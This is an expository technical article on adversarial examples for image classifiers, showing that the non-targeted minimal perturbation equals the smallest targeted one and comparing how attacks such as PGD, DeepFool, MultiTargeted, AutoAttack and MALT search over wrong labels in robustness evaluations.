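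Carlini and Wagner remark that untargeted attacks are "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. This is true on a given classifier with three or more labels, because the targeted solutions for all labels determine the non-targeted solution, but not the reverse. However, a solver that could handle the non-targeted problem for every possible classifier could also handle every targeted problem, by merging all labels other than the target t into one. Merging can make a simple classifier more complicated. If f has linear logits, the merged label's logit, max_{i≠t} z_i, generally isn't linear, so a non-targeted method that works only for linear classifiers no longer applies.

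### Sets of acceptable labels

Many attackers would be satisfied with some wrong labels but not others. Someone who tampers with a stop sign might want a car to read it as a speed limit, and not care which. Let T be the set of labels that such an attacker accepts, with y not in T, and define

d_T(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ∈ T }.

The inputs with an acceptable label are the union of the regions R_t for t in T, so the proof above gives

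d_T(x) = min over t ∈ T of d_t(x).

T contains one label in a targeted attack and every label except y in a non-targeted attack. Liang and Samavi (2021) describe both attacks this way in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) writes both as one minimal-distance problem with a target set. T can also be of intermediate size. Gambella and colleagues note that their formulation of the non-targeted problem covers any T that excludes y if the constraint is changed to require a label in T.

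Enlarging T never raises the distance, because a minimum over more numbers cannot be larger. Suppose that a picture of a stop sign has these targeted distances:

| Target label | Distance |
|---|---|
| Yield | 0.3 |
| No entry | 0.5 |
| Speed limit 50 | 0.6 |
| Speed limit 30 | 0.8 |

An attacker who accepts only "speed limit 30" must make a change of at least 0.8. If the attacker also accepts "speed limit 50", the distance falls to 0.6, and adding "no entry" lowers it to 0.5. Once "yield" is also acceptable, the attack is non-targeted and the distance is 0.3. Accepting another label reduces the distance only if that label is nearer than all the labels already accepted. For example, adding "speed limit 30" to a set that contains "speed limit 50" does not change the distance for this picture.

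In the fixed-budget problem, the corresponding result is that a non-targeted attack can succeed within a budget ε if and only if a targeted attack can succeed within ε for some t ≠ y. Any change within the budget that produces a wrong label is a successful targeted attack for that label, and any successful targeted attack is a misclassification. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) calls a label "reachable" if some change within the budget produces it. When the only reachable label is the original one, the input has no adversarial example at that budget. With ε = 0.55, the reachable wrong labels for the stop sign are "yield" and "no entry", so a non-targeted attack can succeed but an attack targeting the speed limits cannot.

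Equivalently, an input is robust at budget ε only if targeted attacks fail for all K − 1 targets. Gambella and colleagues define the "pointwise robustness" of a classifier at x as the infimum of the budgets ε at which some input within L∞ distance ε of x gets a wrong label, which is d(x) in the L∞ norm.

Calculating robust accuracy therefore requires combining the results of targeted attacks image by image. Suppose a classifier with three labels correctly classifies all ten images in a test set, so each image has two possible targets. Within the budget, attacks toward the first target succeed on three images, and attacks toward the second succeed on three different images. Each set of attacks alone leaves 70% of the images correctly classified, but robust accuracy against a non-targeted attack is 40%.

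### A linear example

The equality doesn't identify the nearest label. A natural guess is the runner-up, meaning the wrong label with the highest logit at x. A classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show that the guess can be wrong. Both inputs may take any value, and the logits are

z₁ = 2, z₂ = x₁ + 1, z₃ = 4x₂.

At x = (0, 0) the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The classifier outputs label 1, which is correct, and label 2 is the runner-up. To get label 2, the attacker must raise x₁ past 1. To get label 3, raising x₂ past 0.5 is enough. So d₂(x) = 1 and d₃(x) = 0.5, and the non-targeted distance is 0.5. The nearest label is label 3, the one with the lowest logit. (These distances are the same in L2 and L∞, because each logit depends on at most one input.)

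Label 3 starts further behind but catches up faster. Its logit is 2 below that of label 1 and gains 4 for each unit of change, while label 2 is only 1 below but gains just 1 per unit. For any linear classifier, the L2 distance at which label t draws level with the correct label y is

(z_y(x) − z_t(x)) / ‖w_t − w_y‖₂,

where w_t is the list of coefficients in the logit of label t. The numerator is the gap, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a change of the input can close it.

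*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves a lemma to this effect to motivate MALT, a method of choosing targets. The lemma's formula mistakenly omits the constant terms of the logits, such as the 1 in z₂, and the absolute value that makes the result a distance. Without the constants, it gives zero for every label at (0, 0). MALT's score for a neural network uses the full difference between the logits, so the missing constants do not affect the attack.

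If we add a fourth label with the logit z₄ = 3x₁ + 0.2, this logit is 0.2 at (0, 0) and exceeds z₁ when x₁ passes 0.6. No other logit is higher there, so d₄(x) = 0.6.

With label 4 added, no input is classified as label 2 either. Label 2 would need a higher logit than label 1, which requires x₁ > 1, and a higher logit than label 4, which requires x₁ < 0.4. The logits of labels 1 and 2 are still equal at a distance of 1, at the point (1, 0), but both are 2 there, while z₄ is 3.2.

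| Label | Logit at (0, 0) | Distance at which it overtakes label 1 | Targeted distance with three labels | Targeted distance with four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |

With four labels, the order by logit (2, 4, 3) is the reverse of the order by distance (3, 4, 2). No perturbation can reach the runner-up, label 2.

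Adding a label to the attacker's set T doesn't change any targeted distance, but adding one to the classifier can. The new label's logit can exceed the old ones, so the targeted distances of the existing wrong labels can rise, as happened to label 2, but never fall. As long as x keeps its correct label, a new wrong label can only enlarge the set of misclassified inputs, so the non-targeted distance d(x) falls or stays the same.

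### Overtaking and winning

The table contains two kinds of distance, and they are easy to confuse. Label t overtakes the correct label where z_t > z_y. It wins only where z_t is higher than every other logit. Call the distance at which it overtakes the pairwise distance:

o_t(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : z_t(x′) > z_y(x′) }

Winning implies overtaking, so o_t(x) ≤ d_t(x), and the table shows that the two can differ without limit. The gap can also be small. If the fourth logit is 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.2 instead, label 2 can still win, but the closest place where it wins is next to (1, 0.3), at an L2 distance of about 1.04 instead of 1.

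One might therefore expect the smallest pairwise distance to underestimate d(x). It never does. If any label t overtakes y at some input x′, then y no longer has the highest logit there, and the classifier gives x′ a wrong label. That label may not be t, but a non-targeted attack accepts it anyway. So d(x) ≤ o_t(x) for every t ≠ y, and together with o_t(x) ≤ d_t(x) this gives

d(x) ≤ min o_t(x) ≤ min d_t(x) = d(x).

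The first and last quantities are equal, so all three are equal. The argument does not require the logits to be linear. It also fills a gap in the proof by Melamed and colleagues, which takes the smallest pairwise distance over the labels without considering whether another label might have a larger logit at the point that attains it.

If one label has a strictly smaller pairwise distance than all the others, a perturbation just large enough for it to overtake y is too small for any other label to do so. Its logit is then the highest. In the example, labels 3, 4 and 2 overtake label 1 at distances 0.5, 0.6 and 1, so d₃(x) = o₃(x) = 0.5.

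A non-targeted attack succeeds when at least one wrong label's logit exceeds that of y, which is the condition Gambella and colleagues use to define a non-targeted adversarial example. A targeted attack succeeds only when the target's logit exceeds all the others. For a linear classifier, the non-targeted distance is therefore the smallest of K − 1 values of a simple formula, while computing a targeted distance requires finding the nearest point that satisfies K − 1 inequalities together.

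Some practical attacks depend on this. AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of four attacks, includes FAB, which repeatedly approximates the network's decision boundaries by flat ones. According to *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the non-targeted version of FAB considers all K − 1 boundaries between the correct label and the wrong ones, while the targeted version considers only the boundary between the correct label and the target. Crossing that boundary achieves overtaking but might not achieve winning. This does no harm to measurements of non-targeted robustness. In the four-label example, an attacker who aims at label 2 by raising x₁ enters the region of label 4 at a distance of 0.6, and so finds a valid non-targeted example even though label 2 has no region.

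### Ties, borders and inputs already misclassified

The smallest targeted distance equals the non-targeted distance however the classifier breaks ties, because both are infima. However, there may be no input that attains the infimum, so an optimal solution may not exist. In the linear example, labels 1 and 3 tie at (0, 0.5). If the classifier chooses label 1 there, the problem has no optimal solution, though the attacker can find solutions arbitrarily close to optimal.

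An approximate version carries over. If the size of a targeted example for the nearest label is within a small amount η of that label's distance, then it is within η of d(x). Conversely, if a non-targeted example has label s and its size is within η of d(x), then d_s(x) is also within η of d(x), but s need not be the nearest label. In the four-label example, an adversarial example with label 4 at distance 0.61 is within 0.11 of the non-targeted distance, although the nearest label is 3.

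Two labels can also be equally near, in which case the non-targeted distance is still a single number but the solution can have either label. If two labels' logits reach that of y at the same point, a targeted distance can depend on whether a tie for the highest logit counts as success. For example, suppose the three-label classifier has another label, 5, with the logit z₅ = 8x₂ − 2. Labels 3 and 5 both tie with label 1 at x₂ = 0.5, and beyond that point label 5 always has a higher logit than label 3. Label 3 therefore has a pairwise distance of 0.5 but never has the highest logit on its own. Its targeted distance is 0.5 if a tie counts as success and infinite if it does not. The non-targeted distance is 0.5 under both conventions because label 5's logit rises above label 1's immediately beyond that point. It would depend on the convention only if some wrong label's logit touched that of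 y without ever rising above it nearby.

Formulations of the problem differ on whether a tie counts as success, sometimes within one paper. Gambella and colleagues give one version in which it does, because the optimiser may pick any label that attains the highest score. In another version, a wrong label's score must strictly exceed that of y. To make this condition usable in a solver, they add up the amounts by which wrong labels' scores exceed y's score and require the sum to be greater than a small positive number ν. The solution then lies slightly past the border. In the three-label example, the condition becomes 4x₂ − 2 > ν, so the distance rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + ν/4.

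If x lies on a border and the classifier resolves the tie correctly, then f(x) = y but d(x) = 0, because some inputs arbitrarily close to x get a wrong label. At least one targeted distance is then also zero.

If the classifier already mislabels x, both sides of the equality are zero, although the targeted distances for wrong labels other than the model's output may still be large. Carlini and Wagner note that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, the best-case attack requires no change in 20% of cases. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues exclude such inputs from the attack's success rate, then multiply the clean accuracy by one minus that rate to get the accuracy under attack. For example, with 80% clean accuracy and a 50% success rate, the accuracy under attack is 40%.

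The equality requires both sides to use the same definition of "wrong". Suppose that the correct label of (0, 0) in the three-label example is 3, but the classifier outputs 1. If success means any label other than the correct one, d(x) = 0 because the input is already misclassified. If success means any label other than the model's original prediction, the distance is 0.5, and the attacker succeeds by changing the output to the correct label. The equality also holds under this second definition, provided that label 3 counts as a target. If success meant a change of prediction but only incorrect labels were allowed as targets, the comparison would be between 0.5 and the distance of 1 for label 2, and the equality would appear to fail.

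### What the equality assumes

The result rests on four premises:

- One input. Both sides refer to the same x, and the minimum over labels comes before any averaging. If one image has distances 1 and 3 to two wrong labels, and another image has distances 3 and 1, the average distance is 2 for each label, but the average non-targeted distance is 1. A single change that must work on many inputs is a different problem.
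- One deterministic model that the attacker knows. The classifier must give an input the same label every time, and the targeted and non-targeted problems must involve the same classifier.
- Every wrong label counted. Leaving labels out can only raise the minimum. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, Carlini and Wagner approximated the best case by trying 100 random targets for each image. If one label is nearer than all the others, such a sample includes it only about one time in ten.
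- Exact minima. Attacks return upper bounds, and the smallest of several upper bounds is still only an upper bound on d(x). Suppose that in the linear example a non-targeted attack returns a change of 0.55, and a targeted attack on label 3 returns one of 0.51. The equality is intact, and the non-targeted attack has missed a closer example. If instead the non-targeted attack returns an example with label 3 at 0.51, and the targeted attack on label 3 returns 0.55, then the targeted attack has missed one.

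## How attacks search for the nearest wrong class

Attacks on neural networks don't find exact minima. If they did, one non-targeted attack would return the same distance as the smallest found by K − 1 targeted attacks, and the targeted ones would be unnecessary. On most of the image classifiers that researchers have compared, however, a set of targeted searches finds adversarial examples that repeated non-targeted searches miss.

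Most of the evidence comes from fixed-budget attacks. If a targeted search succeeds on an image within a budget ε and a non-targeted search fails, the non-targeted search has missed an adversarial example. A failed search can only make a model look more robust than it is, so when two attacks give different robust accuracies for the same model and budget, the lower figure is closer to the true value.

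### Following the leading label

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the image, or from a random point within ε of it, and repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises a surrogate loss fastest. If a step leaves the permitted set, the attack moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. Evaluators usually run PGD from several random starting points (restarts) because a single run can get stuck.

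Non-targeted attacks commonly use the margin max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y as their loss, which is positive exactly when some wrong label's logit exceeds the correct label's. At any given image, the gradient of this margin is the gradient of z_i − z_y for the wrong label i with the highest logit. Each step therefore moves the image toward that label, even if another label's decision boundary is nearer.

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give a small linear classifier on which this goes wrong:

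z₁ = 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂, z₂ = x₁ − 0.01x₂, z₃ = −0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂.

At the input (−0.45, −0.8), the logits for labels 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.11, −0.44 and −0.49, so label 2 is the runner-up to the correct label, 1. The nearest point classified as label 2 is 0.72 away in L2, but the nearest classified as label 3 is only 0.50 away. With a budget of 0.6, a search that starts at the input and raises the largest wrong logit relative to the correct one moves straight towards label 2. It gets stuck at the edge of the permitted set, where label 2's logit is still 0.09 too low, whereas a search aimed at label 3 succeeds.

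Antoniou and colleagues set the budget at 0.4 and report that a search with cross-entropy succeeds where the margin fails. With the coefficients they print, no attack could succeed at that budget, because no wrong label lies within 0.4. A budget of 0.6 produces the contrast they describe. The gradient of cross-entropy combines all the wrong labels, each weighted by its current probability, and labels 2 and 3 are almost equally probable at the start. The search moves between the two directions at first and ends in the region of label 3.

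Switching to cross-entropy often weakens the attack, however. Antoniou and colleagues ran PGD with the margin loss and with cross-entropy on 25 robust models, using 100 steps and no restarts. Robust accuracy was lower with the margin loss on 22 models, lower with cross-entropy on 2, and tied on 1.

### DeepFool: choosing the nearest border at each step

An attack can also choose its direction by estimated distance. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, treats the network as linear around the current image and applies the distance formula for linear classifiers:

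1. Compute every label's logit and the gradient of that logit at the current image.
2. For each wrong label t, estimate the L2 distance to its border with y as (z_y − z_t) / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_y‖₂, the gap between the logits divided by the size of the difference between their gradients.
3. Take the label with the smallest estimate and move to its estimated border by the shortest route, which is along ∇z_t − ∇z_y.
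4. If the image now has a wrong label, stop. Otherwise repeat from the new image.

A slight overshoot carries the image across the border. On a linear classifier the estimates are exact, so one step is enough. In the three-label example of the previous section, DeepFool would estimate a distance of 1 to the border with the runner-up and 0.5 to the border with the label that has the lowest logit, so it would move straight toward the lowest-logit label.

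The attack needs several steps when the border is curved. Suppose the input is a single number x, the correct label's logit is always 0, and the only wrong label has the logit 2x − x² − 0.75, which reaches 0 at x = 0.5. In this case the attack is Newton's method for solving an equation, and its first three steps from x = 0 lead to 0.375, 0.488 and 0.4998.

With more labels, the linear estimate can pick the wrong one. Take two inputs and the logits

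z₁ = 0, z₂ = x₁ − 1, z₃ = x₂ + 4x₂² − 1.5.

The classifier correctly outputs label 1 at (0, 0). The logits of both wrong labels have gradients of size 1 there, so DeepFool estimates a distance of 1 for label 2 and 1.5 for label 3. It moves to (1, 0), crosses into label 2 and stops. But label 3's logit, z₃, rises faster as x₂ grows, and the region for label 3 begins at (0, 0.5). The non-targeted distance is therefore 0.5, half of what DeepFool returns. A targeted search for label 3 that shrinks the perturbation after each success, as DDN does, could find the closer example.

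Even when DeepFool finds the nearest wrong class, its perturbation can be larger than necessary. Each step is the shortest from the current image, but the steps combined may not give the smallest perturbation of the original. Carlini and Wagner's attack, run with each wrong class as the target, found smaller perturbations than DeepFool did.

### MultiTargeted: one search for each label

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) keeps ordinary PGD and changes only the loss. Its MultiTargeted attack targets each wrong label t in turn, starting from a random permitted point and maximising z_t − z_y. The search therefore keeps moving toward t even when another label has a higher score. To keep the total computation the same, the attack divides the restarts among the wrong labels. If an ordinary attack on a ten-label classifier gets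 180 restarts, MultiTargeted gets 20 for each of the nine wrong labels.

Despite its name, this attack is non-targeted, because it accepts any misclassification along the way. It therefore doesn't matter that the loss z_t − z_y compares the score of label t only with that of the correct label.

Their one-dimensional example shows what separate losses can gain. With numbers added, let δ be the change to a single input, limited to the range from −1 to 1, let label 1 be correct, and let

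z₂ − z₁ = 0.4δ − 0.5 and z₃ − z₁ = −0.6δ − 0.5.

Label 2's score rises relative to the correct label's as δ increases, but is still 0.1 below it at δ = 1. Label 3's relative score rises as δ decreases, and is 0.1 above the correct label's at δ = −1. The margin, the larger of these two differences, is V-shaped with its minimum at δ = 0. An ordinary attack that starts to the right of 0 therefore climbs to δ = 1 and fails, while one that starts to the left climbs to δ = −1 and succeeds. With two random starts, its chance of success is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. MultiTargeted instead uses one run for each wrong label, and it always succeeds because its run for label 3 moves left from any starting point.

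The ordinary attack does worse if the reachable label leads in only a small part of the range. In a second example by Gowal and colleagues, two restarts succeed only 25% of the time, so about 13% of starting points lead to success.

In a test on a million three-label linear classifiers with random coefficients between −1 and 1, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which some permitted change causes misclassification. MultiTargeted is certain to succeed on all of them. Ordinary PGD always succeeded when both wrong labels were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. In tests with more labels, it also did worse when fewer wrong labels were reachable. Robust models leave few wrong labels reachable, so ordinary PGD is least reliable for testing them.

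Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the largest possible margin if the logits are linear, the set of permitted inputs is convex, and the attack makes at least K − 1 runs. The proof begins by exchanging two maxima:

max over x′ of max_{t≠y} (z_t − z_y) = max_{t≠y} of max over x′ (z_t − z_y)

The right-hand side consists of K − 1 separate problems, each of which maximises a linear function. On a convex set, every local maximum of a linear function is also a global one, so gradient ascent will reach the global maximum if it takes enough steps. The margin on the left is a maximum of linear functions, which makes it convex, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum that isn't global, as it does on the V.

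The theorem requires the network to be linear only within the budget. Many models that have undergone adversarial training, or training on adversarial examples, roughly meet this condition. Gowal and colleagues computed the logits' gradients at 100 random points within the budget around each of ten test images. On robust models for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with ten labels, the gradients varied little from point to point.

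On these models, MultiTargeted did better than ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation. With 180 runs of 1,000 steps per image, it reduced robust accuracy from 44.51% to 44.05% on one CIFAR-10 model and from 53.70% to 53.07% on another. The setup favoured ordinary PGD, because Gowal and colleagues tuned its settings for each model but kept MultiTargeted's fixed. More restarts hardly helped ordinary PGD, and on the first model one MultiTargeted run per label was more effective than hundreds of them.

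The choice of search can also change which defence looks better. On ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 labels, ordinary PGD made a network with added "denoise" blocks look more robust than the standard version, but under MultiTargeted the two looked equally robust. Both networks were trained against attacks with random targets. Gowal and colleagues suggest that attacks can reach fewer labels on the denoising network, which would make it harder for an ordinary search to break.

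### Where separate targets don't help

The theorem doesn't hold if the set of permitted inputs isn't convex, even when the classifier is linear. Gowal and colleagues illustrated a case with two inputs and three labels in which the ordinary attack succeeds from more starting points than MultiTargeted does. Shifting the input slightly reverses the result. Fixing the target removes one reason a search gets stuck, but it can still get stuck because of the shape of the permitted set.

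Curvature has a similar effect in a neural network. On a robust MNIST model, with 1.8 million steps per image for each attack, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21% and MultiTargeted to 88.43%, a difference of 22 images out of 10,000. The 88.36% that Gowal and colleagues report for MultiTargeted in their abstract comes from a combined attack that also uses the margin loss. Taking the best result for each image across all three attacks gave 88.18%, so ordinary PGD failed on only three images where another attack succeeded.

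Gowal and colleagues explain the result by the model's behaviour near test images, which is much less linear than that of the CIFAR-10 models. Random restarts then matter more, and MultiTargeted has fewer of them for each loss. They tested this explanation on three MNIST models:

| MNIST model | Ordinary PGD, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 20 runs per label | MultiTargeted, 180 runs per label |
|---|---|---|---|
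| Robust model above | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Second model of the same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Smaller, more linear model | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

In the first two columns of results, which compare the attacks at equal compute, MultiTargeted is stronger only on the smaller model. With nine times as many runs, it roughly catches up on the other two. This pattern agrees with the explanation, though three models are a small sample.

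### AutoAttack's comparison of restarts and targets

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, provides the widest comparison. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of APGD (Auto-PGD), a form of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point it has found. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a margin divided by a gap between logits, as in ALMA. The other two attacks are FAB and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

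To choose between targeted and non-targeted attacks, Croce and Hein ran both versions of FAB and of APGD with the rescaled margin loss on a large set of published defences. The non-targeted attacks used five random restarts, while the targeted attacks ran once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.

| Attack | Datasets | Cases | Targeted stronger | Non-targeted stronger | Equal |
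|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | 36 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| FAB | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 29 | 1 | 2 |
| APGD | MNIST | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| FAB | MNIST | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The targeted attacks used nine runs of 100 steps and the non-targeted ones five, so some of the advantage could come from extra computation. For APGD, that probably isn't the main cause. In its 36 cases outside MNIST, targeting lowered robust accuracy by a median of about 2.5 percentage points and at most by 12.5, from 48.41% to 35.93%, whereas Gowal and colleagues had found that many more ordinary restarts changed little on robust CIFAR-10 models. On MNIST the non-targeted versions usually did better despite having fewer runs, which fits the earlier finding that restarts matter more there.

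FAB gained much less from fixed targets, with a median of about 0.3 points. Its non-targeted version already checks the borders with all K − 1 wrong labels at every step, as DeepFool does, so it isn't limited to the wrong class with the highest logit. This probably explains most of the difference in gains between the two attacks.

Outside MNIST, non-targeted APGD beat targeted APGD in only one case, against a classifier whose output jumps as the input changes. Gradients provide little information about such a model, whichever label the attack targets. Non-targeted APGD reduced robust accuracy to 31.27% and targeted APGD to 32.34%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

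A weak search can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, added unlabelled photographs to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They reported a robust accuracy of 56.30% against MultiTargeted, up from the previous best of 52.58%, and found MultiTargeted significantly stronger than a computationally intensive PGD attack with random restarts. In the AutoAttack comparison, their model's robust accuracy was 62.03% against five non-targeted runs of APGD and 56.27% against nine targeted runs. Using only the non-targeted runs would have overstated the model's robustness by nearly six points, more than the improvement that Uesato and colleagues reported.

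AutoAttack includes the targeted versions of FAB and APGD with the rescaled margin, and it counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. The cross-entropy version of APGD remains non-targeted, partly because it gave the best results on classifiers with random components. The targeted attacks did poorly on MNIST, but this did not change the choice, since Square Attack was stronger than both there.

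Changing the loss during a run recovers much of the advantage of separate targets at a lower cost. Antoniou and colleagues split 100 steps of PGD into three equal parts, which used cross-entropy, the margin and the rescaled margin in turn. On all 25 of their models, this left a lower robust accuracy than any of the three losses alone. Five of their CIFAR-10 models also appear in the AutoAttack comparison:

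| Accuracy without attack | Non-targeted APGD, 500 steps | Alternating losses, 100 steps | Targeted APGD, 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.69% | 60.64% | 59.97% | 59.54% |
| 87.11% | 56.96% | 55.35% | 54.94% |
| 84.92% | 54.04% | 53.41% | 53.10% |
| 87.03% | 52.65% | 50.27% | 49.32% |
| 87.20% | 47.33% | 45.32% | 44.85% |

On these models, a single run with alternating losses did better than five non-targeted runs of APGD and came within one point of nine targeted runs. Alternating between the margin and its rescaled version had almost no effect, so the benefit depends on cross-entropy. Cross-entropy likely helps because it gives weight to several labels, so the search can settle on a different one before switching to the margin. Antoniou and colleagues suggest wider exploration as the reason, because switching losses made the search visit points that were farther apart.

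### The cost of trying every label

Trying every wrong label for an image takes nine targeted searches with a ten-label classifier and 999 with an ImageNet classifier. At 100 steps each, with one forward and one backward pass per step, the 999 searches would take 199,800 passes. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also searches over the constant c, would take about 200 million gradient computations.

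DeepFool and non-targeted FAB do not run separate searches, but they need the gradient of every logit at every step. The computation and memory for this grow in proportion to K, so the AutoAttack comparison has no results for non-targeted FAB on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, or on ImageNet.

A practical attack on a classifier with many labels therefore tries only a few of them. Gowal and colleagues found that MultiTargeted beat ordinary PGD on three of four CIFAR-10 models and all three ImageNet models when it tried only the two wrong labels with the highest logits. AutoAttack tries the nine wrong labels with the highest logits. Ranking labels this way ignores how quickly each logit can rise, so both attacks can leave out the nearest label, as the linear example in the previous section showed.

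MALT, the targeting method of Melamed and colleagues, ranks labels by the distance estimate that DeepFool uses. DeepFool recalculates this estimate at every step, whereas MALT calculates it once, at the original image. MALT takes the 100 wrong labels with the highest logits, estimates the distance to each, and runs targeted APGD on the nine that appear nearest. In two ImageNet examples, AutoAttack failed and MALT succeeded by targeting labels that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

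A single calculation is useful only if the gradients change little on the way to the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues measured this change on one CIFAR-100 model and one ImageNet model. It was very small in random directions and larger in adversarial ones, although the logits stayed close to their linear approximation. They also proved a version of near-linearity for two-layer networks trained on data in a low-dimensional subspace. Those networks have a single output, so the proof doesn't directly cover ranking many labels.

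The score's formula comes from a lemma about L2 distance, but the experiments limit the L∞ size of the change. For a linear classifier, the exact L∞ distance is the gap divided by the L1 norm of the gradient difference, which can rank the labels differently.

In the tests, MALT was slightly stronger than AutoAttack. On five robust ImageNet models, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, or one to three of the 5,000 test images. The most accurate of the five had a robust accuracy of 59.84% under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack. On four CIFAR-100 models, the difference was between zero and 0.07 points, or at most seven of 10,000 images. On one ImageNet model, scoring all the labels instead of the top 100 gave the same robust accuracy.

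MALT was also about five times faster on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. Melamed and colleagues count the passes for an image that survives every attack:

| Component | Passes in AutoAttack | Passes in MALT |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring 100 labels | – | 100 |
| Targeted APGD on nine labels | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Non-targeted APGD | 200 | – |
| Targeted FAB on nine labels | 2,727 | – |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | – |
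| Total | 9,727 | 1,900 |

MALT saves time by leaving out the other three attacks in AutoAttack. Targeted APGD on the nine classes with the highest logits would be just as fast, and in the AutoAttack paper it came within 0.1 points of the full ensemble on all four CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. The new ranking itself lets the attack succeed on a few more images and puts the target classes in a better order. On one ImageNet model, attacks succeeded more often when they targeted the label MALT ranked first than when they targeted the label with the highest logit. Leaving out the other attacks also carries a risk that these tests could not reveal, because all nine models come from the top of a public robustness ranking. On the classifier whose output jumps, targeted APGD alone would have left robust accuracy nearly 14 points higher than the full ensemble did.

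### Targets and restarts in minimum-norm attacks

Apart from FAB, the attacks compared so far all used a fixed perturbation budget. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues tested how best to use computation in attacks that minimise the distance itself. Each solver could run once without a target or once towards each of nine wrong labels, with any misclassification counted as success. All but two solvers could also run from five random starts. An automatic procedure then decided which runs to include.

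The procedure starts with no attacks. At each stage it adds the run, or extends the run, that brings the largest improvement per query, and it stops when the total reaches a limit. It measures improvement over the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, by how close the selected attacks come to the best curve that the entire pool produces. Scionis and colleagues chose the attacks using 17 robust models and tested the choice on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the procedure divided them as follows:

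| Norm | First non-targeted runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| L1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| L2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| L∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

Targeted runs used about 40% of the queries for the L0 and L2 norms and almost none for L1 and L∞. With a limit of 4,000 queries, the procedure selected no targeted runs for any norm.

The L∞ result and the AutoAttack comparison come from experiments that measured different things, so they need not conflict, even though most of the AutoAttack cases were also in L∞ and targets nearly always beat restarts there. Croce and Hein changed one attack at a time and measured robust accuracy at one budget. The procedure behind the L∞ result chose from several solvers and losses, so another solver could already have found what a targeted run would add. It also had to give a more probable label at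 least as many queries as a less probable one, so reaching a near label far down the list took many queries.

At the standard L∞ budget, the 12,000-query ensemble was slightly weaker than AutoAttack, leaving the 13 test models with 0.2 points more robust accuracy on average. Over the whole curve, it came at least as close as AutoAttack to the pool's best on 10 of the 13 models. AutoAttack's targeted runs may explain its advantage at the standard budget, but the two ensembles differ in too many other ways to be sure.

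In L2, the selected attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models at the standard budget. They already did so with 4,000 queries, when they included no targeted runs. A varied set of non-targeted attacks can therefore match or beat an ensemble that includes nine targets, even though repeated runs of one non-targeted attack usually do worse than the same attack with targets.

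## How much more a chosen label costs

The ratio d_t(x)/d(x) compares the size of the smallest perturbation that produces label t with the size of the smallest that produces any wrong label. It is 1 for the nearest wrong label and at least 1 for every other. On the toy image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the L∞ distances are 0.2 for label 2 and 0.35 for label 1, so reaching label 1 takes a perturbation 1.75 times as large. The equality sets no upper limit on the ratio, which is infinite for a label the classifier never outputs. Only measurements can show how large the ratio is on real networks.

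### Best, average and worst case

Carlini and Wagner report three summaries of an image's targeted distances. The best case is the smallest of these distances, which by the equality is d(x). The average case is the distance to a wrong label picked uniformly at random. The worst case is the largest distance over all wrong labels. For the toy image, the three values are 0.2, 0.275 and 0.35.

They ran their L2 attack on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network Inception v3 classified correctly. The results date from 2016 and are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives mean L2 distances, with DeepFool's non-targeted results for comparison:

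| Dataset | Best case | Average case | Worst case | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

The perturbation needed to reach a random label was about 1.3 times as large as for the nearest label on MNIST, 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 3 times on ImageNet. For the hardest label to reach, the ratios were 1.9, 3 and 6.9, respectively.

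The ImageNet row is less exact than the others. Carlini and Wagner title its columns "untargeted", "average case" and "least likely", but they computed the first and last from only 100 random labels per image. The nearest of 100 labels drawn from 999 is, on average, about the tenth nearest overall, so the true best case is probably below 0.32 and the ratio of 3 is probably too low.

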